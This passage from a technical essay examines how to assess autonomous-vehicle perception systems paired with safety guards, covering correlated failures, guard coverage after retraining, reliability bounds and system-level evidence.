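| Hard | 5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.1025% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 1% | 0.0575% |

Each component still fails on 1% of demands on average, but both now fail together on 5.75 demands in 10,000, nearly six times the 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying the two averages. The guard catches about 94% of the sensor's real errors, not 99%. Hard demands make up 5% of the total but account for just over half of the sensor's failures and 96% of the double failures.

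The correlation coefficient between the two kinds of failure is 0.048, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the components always fail together. When failures are rare, even a correlation this small can account for most of the double failures.

Dependence can also lower the rate of double failures. If the guard never failed on the hard demands and failed on slightly more than 1% of the easy ones, its average failure rate would still be 1%, but double failures would drop to 0.5 in 10,000. A guard is therefore most useful when it rarely fails on the demands that the sensor often fails on, and its average failure rate doesn't show whether this is the case.

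### Coverage belongs to the pair

Engineers already distrust this kind of multiplication for systems that run several versions of the same program. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements. Every program passed its acceptance tests, but further testing found more shared faults than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ashmore and colleagues note that student programs may not be typical of rigorously developed aircraft software.

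Guards mostly escaped this suspicion. They are usually simpler than the component they check and do a different job, so it seems natural that they would make different mistakes. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show that the same difficulty applies to them. Let θ be the chance that the sensor fails on a given demand and *C* the guard's coverage on that demand. Both vary from demand to demand, and averaging over all demands gives:

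P(both fail) = P(sensor fails) × (1 − average *C*) − covariance of θ and *C*

The covariance is negative if coverage tends to be lower on demands where the sensor fails more often. In the example, coverage is 99.5% on easy demands and 89.5% on hard ones, which averages 99%. The product then gives 1 double failure in 10,000, and the covariance adds 4.75 more. In a real system nobody knows the sign of the covariance beforehand, so an estimate that leaves it out may be too high or too low and can't be used as a safe upper limit.

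Testers often sort demands into classes, measure coverage in each class, and average the results according to how common the classes are. Here that gives 99%, which is too high. Under the formula, the correct weights are each class's share of the sensor's failures, 47.5% for easy demands and 52.5% for hard ones, which give 94.25%.

Popov and Strigini call the idea of measuring a checker in isolation "suspect or meaningless". Suppose retraining makes the sensor perfect on easy demands and leaves it unchanged on hard ones. The sensor's failure rate falls by almost half, but double failures fall only from 5.75 to 5.5 in 10,000. Coverage drops to 89.5%, although the guard hasn't changed. Repairing the sensor can even make the system worse, if the repair removes a fault that the guard catches and introduces one that the guard misses.

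Some gaps in coverage are by design. Popov and Strigini call a checker "partial" if its specification lets certain errors through. The map guard is partial because even a flawless version would let through every red light read as green.

### What injected faults can and can't show

Popov and Strigini compare two ways of measuring coverage with artificial faults, and they trust the resulting figure in only one of them.

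The trustworthy case concerns cosmic rays, which occasionally corrupt a computer's memory or processor. Testers can expose the computer to a stronger beam with the same mix of particles, spread over the equipment in the same way. Faults then occur more often, but there is no reason to expect the guard to catch a different share of them. The main exception is a beam so strong that a second fault arrives before the system has dealt with the first.

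For software faults, however, testers insert typical programming mistakes into copies of a product, one per copy. The guard may catch nearly all of these but few of the faults that the developers left in by accident. In principle, coverage in service could be anything from 0 to 100% whatever the experiment found, although Popov and Strigini consider the extremes unlikely. They also reject the common fallback of trusting only the ranking of products and not the measured values, because the best product could happen to get the most damaging set of inserted faults.

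A perception network's errors resemble the software case, because nobody can intensify the process that makes a network misread an unfamiliar traffic light the way one can intensify a beam. Physical damage to the equipment is somewhat easier to imitate. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit with 94 routines that corrupt recorded data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser scanners), at four levels of severity and in bursts of consecutive images. The toolkit is a good way to test whether a guard responds to a damaged lens at all. To get a coverage figure from it, an engineer would still have to justify an estimate of how often each fault occurs in service, and on which demands.

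Popov and Strigini accept fault injection as a way to debug a guard. It can also serve as a minimum standard, since an assessor may reasonably reject any product that cannot handle a set of basic faults.

### A guard that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by estimating the probability that the guard can fail at all, rather than how often it fails. They model a system like Sizewell B's, where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down.

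Let *p*A be the probability that the main component fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*B the probability that the guard is not perfect. If the guard is perfect, the system doesn't fail. If it is imperfect, assume the worst and suppose that it fails every time the main component does. The system then fails only when the main component fails and the guard is imperfect. Imperfection is a permanent fact about the guard, so a hard demand doesn't make it any more likely. Hence:

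P(system fails) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

The two numbers multiply here without any assumption that the components fail independently. The result does depend on several other assumptions:

- A perfect guard never fails on any demand it could meet. The test is whether it does what safety requires, since a program can match its written specification and still be unsafe if the specification is wrong.
- Either component can bring the system to a safe state by itself, and very little machinery connects them. For the red-light vehicle, failures of the recovery action would have to be added.
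- The estimate of *p*A comes from demands like those in service.
- Assessors who doubt one component have no reason to doubt the other as well, apart from shared problems such as a misunderstood requirement.

To cover the shared problems, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* that both components are certain to fail, which makes the limit roughly *C* + *p*A × *p*B. They consider 10⁻⁵ plausible for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*A and 10⁻² for *p*B. The total is then 2 × 10⁻⁵, and because half of it comes from *C*, better components alone could at most halve it. Guidance for Britain's civil nuclear industry sets 10⁻⁵ as the limit for claims about common-cause faults. The invented budget for the red-light vehicle's guarded sensor is 10⁻⁶ failures per demand, so if the nuclear limit applied to road vehicles, shared causes alone could produce ten times as many failures as the budget allows.

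Assessors can also state their confidence in a bound instead of giving a single best estimate. An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Littlewood and Povyakalo, who derived this rule, summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The rule doesn't require the two doubts to be independent.

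### Guards that act when they shouldn't

The same reasoning extends to a monitor that watches a continuously running system, as on an aircraft. Littlewood and Rushby now work with rates per hour and treat missed failures and wrong alarms separately:

Rate of missed failures ≤ *M*₁ + *F*₁ × *P*₁

Rate of wrong alarms ≤ *M*₂ + *F*₂ × *P*₂

*F*₁ is the failure rate of the main system, and *P*₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting those failures. *P*₂ is the probability that the monitor can raise a false alarm at all, and *F*₂ is how often it does so if it can. *M*₁ and *M*₂ account for equipment that the main system and monitor share, such as a common sensor. The total risk is the sum of each rate multiplied by the severity of that kind of failure.

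Even a modest *P*₁ of one in a thousand removes most of the missed failures. Wrong alarms need a stricter limit because the main system's low failure rate doesn't reduce them. If a wrong alarm could be disastrous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that *P*₂ may have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests show that an imperfect monitor would rarely act wrongly.

American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997, is a cautionary example. A monitor on board treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked exactly as specified, so it could have been perfect in the sense of always meeting its specification. The mistake was in specifying roll rate as a sign of an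 electronic fault.

### Why learned perception gets little credit

The correspondence between a monitored quantity and the event that matters varies from one demand to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby say that it must be expressed as a reliability and can't form part of the claim of perfection. Suppose the guard uses learned perception, such as a second neural network that looks for red lights. Every such network misses some lights, and one miss in testing is enough to show that it is imperfect. Then *p*B is 1, the limit is *p*A, and the calculation gives no credit for the guard. The guard may still catch most of the sensor's errors, but engineers have to go back to measuring coverage on the sensor's failures to show that.

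The map guard is an intermediate case. Engineers might plausibly prove its software correct, because it only compares a list of expected lights with the detector's reports, but they can't prove that the map matches the streets. Suppose the detector misses one light in 20,000, the guard's software has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect, and the map lacks 1% of the lights that the detector misses. The guard then fails on at most about 1.1% of the detector's misses, and the combined rate is at most one in 1.8 million. That is within the guarded sensor's total allowance of one in a million, but slightly above the one in 2 million that the budget reserves for missed lights. Nearly all of the rate comes from the map. The 1% must be measured on the lights the detector misses, so the dependence problem remains, although in a smaller part of the argument.

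### Five votes

Using more sensors is another way to get a reliable result from unreliable parts. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of five independent sensors, each with a recall and precision of 0.9, and state that their majority verdict has a recall and precision of 0.991.

The figure for recall is correct. The majority finds an object if at least three of the five sensors do, and the probability of that is 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991. Precision doesn't combine in the same way, because it depends on how many cases are positive. If half are positive, a sensor with a recall and precision of 0.9 has a false positive rate of 10%, and the majority's precision is indeed 0.991. With other proportions, the same starting scores imply a different false positive rate:

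| Share of cases that are positive | False positive rate of one sensor | Precision of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.99997 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.991 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.926 |

The Adelard figure is not cautious if the scores come from a balanced test set, because objects of interest are usually rare on the road. For example, if 5% of cases on a drive are positive, a majority vote of five sensors with a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of only 0.86.

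The report says that its example requires evidence of independence. It adds that sensors which perform worse in rain are unlikely to make consistent errors, whereas all of them may consistently miss an object that was absent from the training data. The worry about training data is sound, but the remark about rain is too optimistic. Suppose each sensor's recall is 0.6 in rain, which covers 10% of cases, and 0.933 otherwise. Average recall is still 0.9, and the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather. A majority vote now misses 3.4% of objects, four times as many as the example implies. Even without consistent errors, the sensors fail together more often because rain makes all five worse at the same time.

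### Two cameras

Adelard also claims that there is a 2% probability that two cameras will both miss a vehicle if their detectors each have a recall of 0.85. This is 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%, rounded down. The multiplication assumes that the detectors miss vehicles independently; without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 15%. Adelard adds in a footnote that the probability depends on conditions such as weather and time of day, and recommends using a worst-case figure where possible.

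An experiment in a driving simulator suggests that 2% is far too hopeful for similar cameras. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how many errors several detectors have in common. No voting rule can correct an error that all of them make. They ran one model on images from cameras 30 centimetres apart, and also ran different models on images from one camera. Their published scores give the sum of each pair's error rates, and from that one can work out the highest rate of shared errors that independence would allow:

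| Pair | Errors shared by both | Highest rate if independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n on two neighbouring cameras | 15.5% | 3.8% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n on one camera | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| FCOS and SSD on one camera | 7.1% | 3.9% |

YOLOv8n alone was wrong on 19.4% of objects, counting both misses and false reports, so a second camera could correct only about a fifth of its errors. A newer model from the same family helped only slightly more. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, shared the fewest errors of the 21 pairs tested, but still nearly twice as many as they would if their errors were independent.

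These figures come from 2,000 images per camera in one simulated town, and some objects in the central camera's view were hidden from the others, so the exact rates won't hold on a real road. They also describe the best that voting could achieve. With five cameras, the shared errors fell to 9.7%, but mean average precision dropped from 0.522 to 0.387 even when the system accepted every camera's detections. Presumably the additional cameras added too many false or misplaced boxes.

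### Cameras and lidar on real roads

A camera and a lidar work on different physical principles, so their errors might be less alike. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The product column below shows the result expected if the two detectors' errors were independent.

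| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Product | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Overall, the two detectors missed the same object about one and a half times as often as the product predicts. Both find distant objects harder to detect, which may explain some of this dependence but not all of it, because the last two columns still differ within distance bands. The ratio between them is largest within 10 metres, where a missed object is most urgent. Both detectors missed the same 23% of cars, almost twice the 12% expected if their misses were independent.

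If the lidar guarded the camera, its coverage of the camera's misses would be 42%. Its recall over all objects is 60%, so an engineer who used recall instead would overestimate coverage by 18 percentage points.

These miss rates are high partly because the labels include distant and partly hidden objects, and because the test counts a badly placed box as a miss. They are rates per object in one image, so we can infer little from them about whole encounters. Cao and colleagues also warn that the labels depend on which two detectors they chose. Even so, these rates are much better evidence than two separate recall figures, because both detectors were tested on the same objects.

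### Causes that the sensor and guard may share

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by which failure conditions each sensor covers. Counting sensors is a poor way to judge it. Radar and lidar use different signals, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that the software for both can have difficulty separating stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same parked car.

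Possenti and colleagues sort faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these, which is a good starting point for a search. Designers should add shared information, shared assumptions and the recovery action. For the red-light vehicle, the search might produce a list like this:

| Shared cause | How it could defeat both sensor and guard | What to examine |
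|---|---|---|
| Fog | It hides the light from the camera and scatters the laser that corrects the vehicle's position on the map | Results for both components on the same foggy approaches |
| Heat or vibration | The camera and lidar drift out of alignment | Alignment after long, hot or rough drives |
| Roadworks | The new light has an unfamiliar housing and isn't on the map | Approaches to recently changed junctions |
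| Common training images | A camera-based guard has the same blind spots as the detector | The origin of both sets of images and labels |
| Common equipment | One power supply, clock or computer stops both | Tests that disconnect or delay each shared part |
| A common assumption | Both teams expect lights beside the road, and one hangs above it | The hazard analysis, with reviewers from outside both teams |
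| Ice | It obscures the lens and lengthens braking | Braking trials in the conditions where the detector fails |

The list should also include the logic that decides whether to pass on an alarm. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005, with plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Designers had probably added that rule to prevent false alarms, but it made the monitor's alarm depend on the system the monitor was supposed to check.

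A long safe record doesn't rule out a shared fault. Ashmore and colleagues describe an Airbus A330 whose three primary flight control computers failed at almost the same time as it touched down at Taipei in June 2020. The crew lost the spoilers, reverse thrust and automatic brakes, and stopped the aircraft about 30 feet from the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights with no other known case of this failure.

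### Evidence that limits dependence

With no evidence about dependence, the probability that both components fail can be as high as the lower of their two failure rates. In the example that is 1%, so a cautious assessor would give the guard no credit. Theory so far does little to tighten this bound. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists limits on the correlation of errors as work still to do, even for simple models. Ashmore and colleagues report that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, treats the difference between two versions of a program as extra protection beyond its other requirements, because that difference usually can't be measured.

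The most direct evidence is a count of how many of the sensor's actual failures the guard caught. If the guard catches 100 independent failures out of 100, a tester can claim coverage of at least 97% with 95% confidence. The claim covers every shared cause that appeared in the test in realistic proportions, including those nobody thought of. It doesn't cover causes that were absent from the test, such as the first snow of winter.

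Adelard's tables also include the claim that sensor failures "have been observed to be independent with 90% confidence", supported by a record of each failure over a million miles. This kind of claim is risky because a test may be too small to reveal dependence. In the example with easy and hard demands, a trial of 1,000 demands would contain no double failure 56% of the time. That result would look consistent with independence, although the true rate of double failures is nearly six times the product of the individual failure rates. It would be safer to claim an upper limit on double failures or a lower limit on coverage, because a small test would then produce a visibly weak result.

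Knowing which conditions are hard also helps. Testers can measure both components separately in rain, at night and at rebuilt junctions, then use the worst results or weight them by the sensor's failures in each condition. Designers can also exclude the worst conditions from the operational design domain. If the vehicle in the example could recognise the hard 5% of demands and refuse to drive itself there, double failures would fall from 5.75 in 10,000 to 0.25. That calculation assumes that failures on the remaining demands are independent. There is good reason to doubt this, because when Cao and colleagues divided their objects by distance, within every band the two detectors still failed together more often than the product of their failure rates predicts.

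## Checking the system again after the sensor or the guard changes

Developers often retrain perception networks, and a new version usually scores better than the one it replaces. A vehicle that combines the better sensor with the same guard may still be no safer, because the guard's coverage can fall by more than the sensor improves.

Suppose a sensor fails on 1% of demands and its guard catches 99% of those failures. In 10,000 demands, the sensor fails 100 times and one failure gets past the guard. Retraining then cuts the sensor's failure rate to 0.2%, but the guard catches only 90% of the remaining failures. The sensor now fails 20 times in 10,000 demands, and two failures get past the guard. The vehicle therefore fails twice as often as before, even though the sensor's failure rate has dropped by 80%.

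Lower coverage does no harm by itself. If retraining had only removed 80 of the 99 failures that the guard used to catch, the guard would catch 19 of the remaining 20. Coverage would drop to 95%, but there would still be one unsafe failure in 10,000 demands. The vehicle becomes less safe only if, as Popov and Strigini warned, the change also introduces errors that the guard misses. This could easily happen to the red-light vehicle. Suppose the old detector missed faint lights, and these misses set off the map guard. The retrained detector reports most of the faint lights, so a count of missed lights would show an improvement, but it occasionally reads red as green, which the map guard can't detect and the count wouldn't include.

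In the numerical example, the vehicle is no worse off as long as coverage stays at 95% or more. To show this level of coverage with 95% confidence, testers need 59 independent sensor failures, and the guard must catch them all. The old sensor would produce that many failures in about 5,900 demands, but the new one would take about 29,500.

### A better controller in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single neural network, which learned by trial and error, controlled the car from perception to motion. The guard was conventional software with its own lidar. It tracked objects between scans, estimated how fast the car was closing on them, and braked if the gap was too short. This guard checked the car's driving instead of a sensor's output, so coverage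 here means the share of impending crashes it prevented.

The researchers saved five versions of the network, C1 to C5, at different stages of one training run. Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The lightest traffic had 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and the other levels doubled the vehicles, the pedestrians or both.

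To measure coverage, the researchers recorded each run without the guard, then replayed the same actions and let the guard brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. They counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. If they had repeated each run with the guard switched on, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard.

These are the results, averaged over the four traffic levels:

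| Training stage | Crashes per km without guard | Coverage | Crashes per km with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.256 |
| C2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.154 |
| C3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.217 |
| C4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.206 |
| C5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.174 |

The guard made every version much safer. But from C2 to C5, the crash rate without the guard fell by 31%, while the rate with it rose by 13%. The contrast was sharpest with twice as many vehicles, where C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the guard and 18% more often with it. An engineer who combined C5's unguarded crash rate with the coverage measured on C2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km for the guarded C5, which is 39% too low.

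Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur and don't claim to know how common it is. The data can't support much more than that. C2 and C5 are three training stages apart. Between neighbouring stages, the controller improved while the guarded car got worse in only one case, from C3 to C4 with extra pedestrians, and the change was small. The published results have no error margins, and each version had at most 600 crashes at each traffic level. By a rough calculation, the 18% rise could be due to chance, the 13% average rise probably isn't, and the fall in coverage is far too large to be.

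The car was also very immature, and even C5 crashed every 3.4 km in the lightest traffic without its guard. Nobody appears to have published a replication with a better-trained car or a second training run. For now, a safety case can't rely on coverage staying as high after retraining, but there is no good estimate of how often it falls this far.

### Training on the errors that the guard caught

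Companies often store images from vehicles in service, label them later and use them for retraining. Ferreira and colleagues expect that retraining on cases a guard flagged will make the system safer in the long run. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using the guard's alerts in training would further reduce the guard's coverage.

This is a reasonable worry, because the errors in flagged images are all ones the guard already catches. If retraining corrects only those, the result is the harmless case above, where coverage drops to 95% and the rate of unsafe failures stays the same. The vehicle usefully stops less often, but it is no safer unless the network also improves on errors the guard misses. Developers can encourage this by deliberately collecting such errors, for example by comparing what the detector reported about a traffic light at 80 metres with what the camera showed from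 much closer.

### A stricter guard that adds to the danger

Suppose sensor failures cause one harmful event per 100,000 km, and engineers set a guard strictly enough to prevent 90% of these events. The guard also stops the vehicle needlessly every 100 km, and one needless stop in 1,000 causes harm, perhaps because the car behind runs into the vehicle. Over 100,000 km, the vehicle makes 1,000 needless stops, which cause one harmful event. The table also includes a looser hypothetical guard, which prevents 80% of the harmful events caused by sensor failures and stops the vehicle needlessly every 1,000 km.

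| Harmful events per 100,000 km | From sensor failures | From needless stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Looser guard | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Stricter guard | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The stricter guard leads to the most harm overall, even though it has the best coverage. Its needless stops mostly reduce safety here, although engineers usually record them as lost availability. The result depends heavily on how often a needless stop causes harm, which varies with traffic and can't be determined by testing the guard alone.

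The CARLA experiment couldn't show this effect because its guard could not cause a crash. But at the two levels with extra vehicles, the guard's false alarm rate rose from 0.4% of time steps at C1 to 0.8% at C5. At ten steps a second, the higher rate averages one false alert every 12 or 13 seconds, although the alerts probably came in bursts. Terrosi and colleagues add that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that trigger risky emergency braking.

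Guards in series also affect each other. Dario and colleagues recommend rejecting clearly unusual images first and leaving finer decisions to the guard that checks the model's outputs. If engineers tighten the first guard, the second one checks a different set of images, so its old coverage figure no longer applies.

### When the brakes change and the guard doesn't

A guard can become unsafe even if its software hasn't changed. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a small vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. Its guard overrode any command that would bring the vehicle closer to an obstacle than its braking distance, *mv*²/2*F*, where *m* is the vehicle's mass, *v* is its speed towards the obstacle and *F* is its maximum braking force.

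The researchers then varied the mass and the braking force. When the guard still used the original values, the vehicle began to collide with obstacles, mainly when it was heavier or had weaker brakes. Giving the guard the new values eliminated the collisions, although the guard also intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Retraining the controller as well made little further difference in most settings.

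The simulation had no noise, and the guard received the exact new values. On a real vehicle, somebody has to measure them. If the red-light vehicle's braking fell from 5 to 2.5 metres per second squared, it would need about 53 metres to stop from 50 km/h, including the one-second delay, instead of 34. A guard that still raised its alarm at 34 metres would raise it far too late, even though it was working as designed.

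### Which evidence survives

MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that after a software or model update, earlier miles may no longer indicate how safe the vehicle is. How much evidence lapses depends on what changed:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Settings to check | Joint test to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Its error rates and the guard's coverage | Confidence threshold, number of images the guard waits before an alarm | Old and new detectors on the same approaches, with the guard running |
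| Stricter or looser guard | Coverage, false alarm rate, harm from needless stops | The guard's threshold and delay | Approaches with and without sensor failures, up to the stop |
| New or moved camera | Results from the old camera's images | Alignment with the map, all image thresholds | Detector and guard on new recordings |
| Weaker brakes or heavier load | Braking trials, share of alarms that come in time | Distance at which the guard must act | Alarms at top speed, up to the stop |
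| New town or season | Rates measured under the old conditions | The map, limits of the operational design domain | Detector and guard on a sample of local approaches |

Other evidence can remain in the safety case after a detector update. A proof that the map guard's software is correct still holds if the detector reports lights in the same format as before, and the braking trials also remain valid.

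Bloomfield and colleagues recommend an impact assessment before any change, partly because a modified network may need its guards to provide more protection. Engineers should also decide then which evidence they will have to renew. After retraining, the Adelard report calls for regression tests to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. Such tests are necessary, but C5 would have passed one that compared crash rates without the guard.

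A better test is to run the old and new versions on the same approaches and list every approach where only the new version fails, or where both fail but in different ways. Testers then check whether the guard and the recovery action handle each of these new failures. Using the same approaches for both versions also lets testers detect a difference with fewer approaches than two separate tests would need.

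Operating experience with the old version can sometimes support a claim about the new one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) considers an assessor who is, say, 95% sure that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate. If the old version has operated long enough without failure, the assessor can be about 95% confident that the new version meets its target, even before the new version has handled any demands, but more experience with the old version can't raise that confidence further.

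The words "whatever the old one's true failure rate" are essential. If the assessor knows only that newer systems of this kind are usually safer than older ones, a very long safe record for the old version can reduce confidence in the new one, because an extremely safe predecessor is hard to improve on.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues' example of a change that qualifies is adding an independent monitor to a safety system, so that the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed. A road vehicle meets this condition only if needless stops are harmless, which they were not in the example above. They exclude changes made to improve performance, because these may not improve safety. Retraining is often such a change, so miles driven with the old version should be treated as weak evidence for the new version's safety unless engineers can argue specifically that it introduces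 no dangerous errors.

### What to watch in service

Conditions change between updates as trees grow in front of traffic lights, lenses get scratched and cities install new lamps. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest regularly reviewing hazard logs and incident reports to check whether the safety case's assumptions about frequencies still hold. TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework* divides monitoring between the manufacturer and the operator. It uses both lagging measures, such as crashes, and leading measures, which may give earlier warning.

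The number of alarms is easy to collect but unreliable as a measure of system performance. In the retraining example, correct alarms fall from 99 to 18 per 10,000 demands while unsafe failures double. By contrast, Stolz and colleagues found that their guard intervened more often when the vehicle was lighter or could accelerate harder, yet the vehicle reached its goal about as often or more often.

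For the red-light vehicle, more useful measures would be the distance at which the detector first reads each light correctly, the stopping distance in ordinary braking, and the number of lights missing from the map. The operator should also review a random sample of approaches in which the guard raised no alarm, because these include its misses. Each measure needs a limit, set in advance, beyond which the operator lowers the speed or stops using the vehicle in those conditions.

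The records also have to be detailed enough for analysts to classify each of the guard's errors as a miss or a false alarm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes logging the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions each time the guard makes a decision. If the log records only that a failure occurred, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be cautious. Alarms are especially hard to classify, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the paper cites the replay method from the CARLA experiment as a way to do this.

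### Full retesting or a phased release

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the learned component requires a new quantitative assessment of the whole architecture. The great advantage of full retesting is that the public isn't exposed to the new version until the evidence supports it. The safety case also doesn't need an argument about how the old and new versions are related. But a company that updates its detector every month may be unable to drive enough miles between updates. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that delay can also be dangerous if the update corrects a critical flaw.

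In a phased release, a few vehicles get the new version first, and more follow if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives this practice a mathematical basis. It calculates how much further the fleet can operate before the probability of an accident exceeds an agreed limit, rather than trying to prove an extremely low accident rate at the outset. The paper calls this distance the "confidence horizon". Safe operation extends the horizon, but a growing fleet uses it up faster. If the horizon is 100,000 km and each vehicle drives 200 km a day, ten vehicles can operate for 50 days, but a hundred can operate for only five.

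A small release will often miss rare failures, though. The retrained sensor in the first example lets through two unsafe failures in 10,000 demands, so a trial of 1,000 demands would have an 82% chance of containing none. The first routes may also be easier than later ones. During the release, vehicles with different versions share the road, so engineers have to check that they interact safely.

Even after full retesting, there is still a case for a gradual start. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be. For a retrained sensor, a reasonable minimum is to repeat the joint tests on recorded approaches, investigate every new failure that the guard misses, and only then release the new version to a few vehicles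 on roads that the tests covered.

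## Getting evidence about the whole system

The top claim in the red-light case is that the vehicle enters a junction on red at most once in 500,000 approaches to a red light, or once in a million miles. Engineers can estimate this rate by calculating it from measured component errors, running the complete software in a simulator, or driving the vehicle on the road and counting failures. Calculation is the cheapest method but relies on the most assumptions. Road driving relies on the fewest, but it can take millions of miles.

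### From a table of errors to a stopped car

A confusion matrix is a table of how often a classifier reports each class, for each true class of object. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use such a table to calculate the probability that a vehicle meets a requirement. Their example is a car on a road divided into 65 cells, with a pavement beside cell 57. The pavement holds a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise. Its speed is the number of cells it crosses per time step and can change by at most one per step.

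The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix what is really on the pavement, say a pedestrian, and the car's starting position and speed.
2. For every position and speed, work out what the controller would do after each possible report. "Pedestrian" makes the car brake for cell 56, "object" makes it slow to a speed of 1, and "nothing" makes it accelerate to its maximum.
3. Give each of these moves the probability of the report that triggers it, taken from the confusion matrix.
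4. Add up the probabilities of all the sequences of moves that meet the requirement. The moves form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one, and standard software can do this sum for very large chains.

In one of the paper's confusion matrices, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times in 15, as an object twice and as nothing three times. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 has only just enough road to stop. To stop in time, it needs nine reports in a row of either "pedestrian" or "object", both of which make it brake, and then a tenth report of "pedestrian". The probability that it stops is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%, even though the classifier's recall for pedestrians is 67%. (The paper prints 0.895, which is ten times too high.)

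This result assumes that each report is independent of the last. If the classifier gave a pedestrian the same label throughout the approach, the car would stop 67% of the time. Assuming independence makes this car look worse, because it needs ten good reports in a row, but makes the red-light vehicle look better, because one timely detection may be enough. Engineers therefore can't tell whether the assumption is cautious or optimistic until they have worked out what the vehicle does with the reports.

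The model also assumes that nothing on the pavement moves, that the classifier is equally accurate at every distance, and that the car responds exactly as planned. A version for the red-light vehicle would need a separate matrix for each range of distances and some memory of recent misses. Even the simple version is useful for choosing a threshold. When Badithela and colleagues accepted lower precision to raise recall, the car stopped for more pedestrians but also stopped more often when no pedestrian was there, so no setting was best for every requirement.

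### An aircraft taxiing in light and dark

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The researchers sorted the results for 11,108 images into five positions and three headings, and built a Markov chain from these sorted results.

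The analysis also included a guard, which checks the network's internal values against rules that tend to indicate an error. About 82% of the images passed. Among those, 76% of headings and 66% of positions were correct, compared with 70% and 62% among all images. When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts. The guard lowered the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway, and the probability of aborting was very small.

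That last figure is doubtful because the model assumes that every new image has the same chance of passing, whatever happened to the images before it. With a limit of three failures, the chance of aborting at a given point is therefore 0.179³, or 0.6%. But two images taken a moment apart on a dark taxiway look almost the same. If one failure always led to two more, the chance of aborting would be 18%.

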